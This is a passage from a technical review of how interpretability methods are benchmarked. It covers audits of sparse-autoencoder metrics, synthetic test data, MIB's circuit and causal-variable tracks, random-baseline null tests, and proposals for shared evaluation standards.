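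A sound metric should also rise as an SAE trains. With 500 features removed, both SCR and TPP fell as training progressed. In one test, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even at its standard setting of ten features, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that training was making those two worse.

The metrics were also poor at distinguishing the small design changes that researchers usually want to compare. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including SCR and TPP at common settings, a different variant scored best with each seed.

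Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka did best. Results on the other three still suggest that reconstruction does not reliably predict performance on other metrics, though the audit did not cover absorption.

### Networks that follow a known algorithm

Tracr, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, compiles short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what attention and feedforward layers can do. For example, a program that counts how often each token occurs becomes a network in which researchers know what every component computes. Because the network is compiled rather than trained, its weights look very different from those of an ordinary model. By default, each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, which makes it much easier to find than a concept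 in superposition.

InterpBench (2024) gets closer to an ordinary model by training the network to follow the algorithm. During training, it replaces one component's activation with its value on another input, and rewards the network for giving the answer the algorithm would give if the corresponding variable had changed. It also makes such replacements in components that should play no part, and penalises any change in the output. The finished network has a known circuit, the set of components and connections that carry out the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that the tasks are still fairly simple because people have to design the circuits by hand.

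### Activations built from known features

An SAE needs only activations, so researchers can also test it without a network. SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in 2026, generates activations from 16,384 known feature directions. Each activation is the sum of the active features plus a constant. Two thirds of the features form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, a "pig" feature could be active only when a "mammal" feature is.

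Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, matched their features to the true directions, and checked whether SAEBench's metrics ranked the SAEs by the quality of the match. Sparse probing with one feature ranked them fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70. TPP at its standard setting had a correlation of about zero. SCR's correlation was 0.65 when ten features were removed but −0.64 when 500 were. The audit also included an ideal SAE that used the true directions and activations, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR even at the standard setting.

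Even sparse probing was poor at distinguishing between the better SAEs. Probes using 16 features detected single concepts with over 99% accuracy for nearly all of these SAEs, while their average cosine similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler set of 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, but the closely related BatchTopK found three of the 3,200.

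It is unclear how much of this applies to trained models. TopK did not stand out in this way when Karvonen and colleagues tested it on Gemma, so either Gemma's activations are unlike the synthetic ones or SAEBench's metrics don't detect the difference. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because their features are independent, unlike a real model's. But their test has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. Twenty random directions in 100 dimensions produce a typical overlap of √(20/100), or 0.45, with any inactive feature, compared with a strength of about 1 for an active one. For 160 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the overlap would be only 0.26.

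Small changes to synthetic data can also change whether a metric appears to work. Across variants of the same synthetic model, SCR's correlation with true quality at its standard setting ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. The evidence against SCR is convincing mainly because SCR also failed on Gemma. Chanin acknowledges that a metric that passes every check on synthetic data could still give wrong results on a language model.

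### MIB's circuit track

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests methods on trained models and has two tracks. The circuit track tests how well methods find the connections that matter for a task. In one task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The other tasks are arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues leave it intact and replace everything outside it with activations from a second input that calls for a different answer. They then compute

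f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the other one, and "nothing" means that every component has been replaced. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything replaced and 4 for the circuit, then f is 3/4, or 0.75.

They calculate f for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections and plot it against circuit size. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that perform the task well. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits differ from the full model, so smaller is better. A circuit with an f of 1.2 does better on the first score than one with an f of 1, but worse on the second, because it evidently leaves out parts of the full model that work against the answer.

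Both scores give little weight to small circuits, which are the easiest to understand. Circuit sizes below 10% make up only a tenth of the horizontal axis, so a method that fails at all of them loses at most about 0.1 if f stays between 0 and 1.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known circuit for the names task, following InterpBench. This let them use AUROC to check directly whether a method ranked the right connections highest. The table compares some of the results with those for GPT-2 on the same task.

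| Method | How it rates a connection | Known circuit: AUROC | GPT-2: distance from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | Replaces it and measures the effect | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | Estimates that effect from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, integrated | Averages the estimate over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | Compares what one component writes with what the next reads | 0.71 | 0.42 |
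| Random | Assigns random ratings | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Methods that did well on the known circuit did not reliably do well on GPT-2, even for the same task. Across all ten methods, the two rankings have a correlation of about zero, or about 0.35 without exact patching, which was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random ratings on the known circuit. Some disagreement is expected, because one score counts correct connections and the other measures behaviour. The team also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow.

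### MIB's causal variable track

The other track tests whether a method can find a single variable inside a model. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one when needed. It carries a one for 17 + 25 but not for 30 + 47. If a method has found where the model stores the carried digit, copying that part of the activation from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps after which the model's answer matches that of the hypothesised algorithm.

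Mueller and colleagues compared swapping directions trained for the purpose (DAS), individual numbers in the activation (neurons), SAE features, and the whole activation. They used the same training procedure to choose which neurons and SAE features to swap. The next table gives some of the scores, averaged over layers.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
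| Position of the right answer, questions about colours | Gemma-2-2B | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Position of the right answer, science questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Carried digit | Llama-3.1-8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Continent of a city | Gemma-2-2B | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |

Neurons beat SAE features in all 16 comparisons, by an average of about 7 points. The gap was small for cities and larger for multiple-choice questions. SAEs are meant to provide better units than neurons, so this result is more damaging than losing to DAS, which learns its directions from the hypothesised algorithm. However, the SAEs came from two public collections, and better SAEs might score higher.

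A low score in this track may mean that the method failed to find a variable or that the model doesn't have it. The benchmark specifies an algorithm for the task but doesn't establish that the model follows it. Results for the carried digit were at chance on Gemma and weak on Llama, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not have such a variable.

High scores can also be ambiguous. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on MIB, in which methods that used small neural networks to locate variables did substantially better than earlier ones. The variables may well have a non-linear form that DAS cannot capture. But a more flexible method also has a greater risk of computing the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Running the same method on an untrained model would help distinguish between the two explanations.

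### Null tests with random models and random SAEs

A null test applies a metric to something that ought to fail. For example, an SAE can be trained on a language model with random weights, which has learned no concepts. Labels for such an SAE's features can still score highly, as they did in the test by Gerasimov and colleagues. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) reports the same problem. This is probably because even a random network responds similarly to the same word each time, so a feature can track that word and get an accurate label. The label then describes the text but gives no information about what a model learns in training.

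Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B, using the JumpReLU design for explained variance and BatchTopK for the other two metrics. The last column gives each metric's baseline score, which comes from predicting the average activation, guessing, or changing nothing, depending on the metric.

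| Metric | Normal SAE | Random decoder | Random encoder | Trivial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| RAVEL | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 | about 0.50 |

The paper reports that its random baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", but in this table they do so only on sparse probing. On RAVEL, the random decoder beat doing nothing by only 0.07 to 0.12, at most about half the normal SAE's margin.

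The near-ties on the other metrics come from a third version, whose decoder directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. It explained 79% of the variance and its labels scored 0.88, compared with 85% and 0.90 for the normal SAE. It scored 0.78 on RAVEL. But the directions can still learn a lot within this limit. One that starts at right angles to a concept can turn until its cosine similarity with the concept is 0.6. This version's dictionary is therefore not meaningless, so its good scores are weaker evidence against the metrics than they appear.

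The tie on sparse probing occurred because the metric uses only the encoder's output, and the SAE with a random decoder had a trained encoder. Sparse probing is therefore a poor way to choose an SAE for steering, which uses the decoder's directions.

If a meaningless dictionary passes a metric, a pass is no evidence that an SAE has found real features. A fail can still rule an SAE out, and the margin over the meaningless dictionary can still be informative. For example, an SAE that scores 0.75 on sparse probing beats the random decoder by 0.05 and guessing by 0.25. The 0.05 margin is the better measure of what the SAE's decoder contributes. Korznikov and colleagues recommend a similar comparison, and stress that they are criticising the evaluations, not SAEs themselves.

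### Should all methods face one standard?

Barez and colleagues want all interpretability methods to face a common set of tests. They point out that people can steer a model with SAE features, circuits or difference-in-means vectors, yet researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction, circuits by faithfulness and vectors by changes in behaviour. They propose five dimensions:

- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches its measured effect.
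- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour the explanation covers.
- **Stability:** whether the findings survive a change of seed, settings or wording.
- **Causal validity:** whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- **Human interpretability:** whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model.

They argue that a strong method should do well on all five criteria, but they leave open how to compare methods with different goals fairly and which criteria to prioritize. Karvonen and colleagues reject a single overall score even for SAEs alone, because any weighting of the metrics would be arbitrary. The two positions are compatible, because a method can be scored on each of the five criteria without combining the scores.

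Even when two papers use the same formula for specificity, their scores are comparable only if they test the same behaviours. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested, including the target. Suppose steering has an effect of 1 on its target and 0.1 on every other behaviour. With ten other behaviours, specificity is 0.5. With 40, it is 0.2, although the steering vector is the same.

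Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that many current claims fall short because the evidence fits several explanations. In their example, a neuron seems to make a translation model choose the masculine form for doctors. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male", and only the first would indicate bias. Testing more examples of the same kind would not show which one it represents.

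A benchmark can distinguish between rival explanations by including inputs on which they disagree. In MIB's multiple-choice tasks, some paired questions differ in both the position and the letter of the right answer, so swapping the position should produce a different output from swapping the letter. This method works only for rival explanations that the designers have thought of.

Standards of this kind could apply to an SAE label, a circuit or a steering vector, because each implies a prediction that can fail. They would not show which method is better for a given task, so someone choosing between an SAE feature and a DiffMean vector would still need a benchmark of that task.
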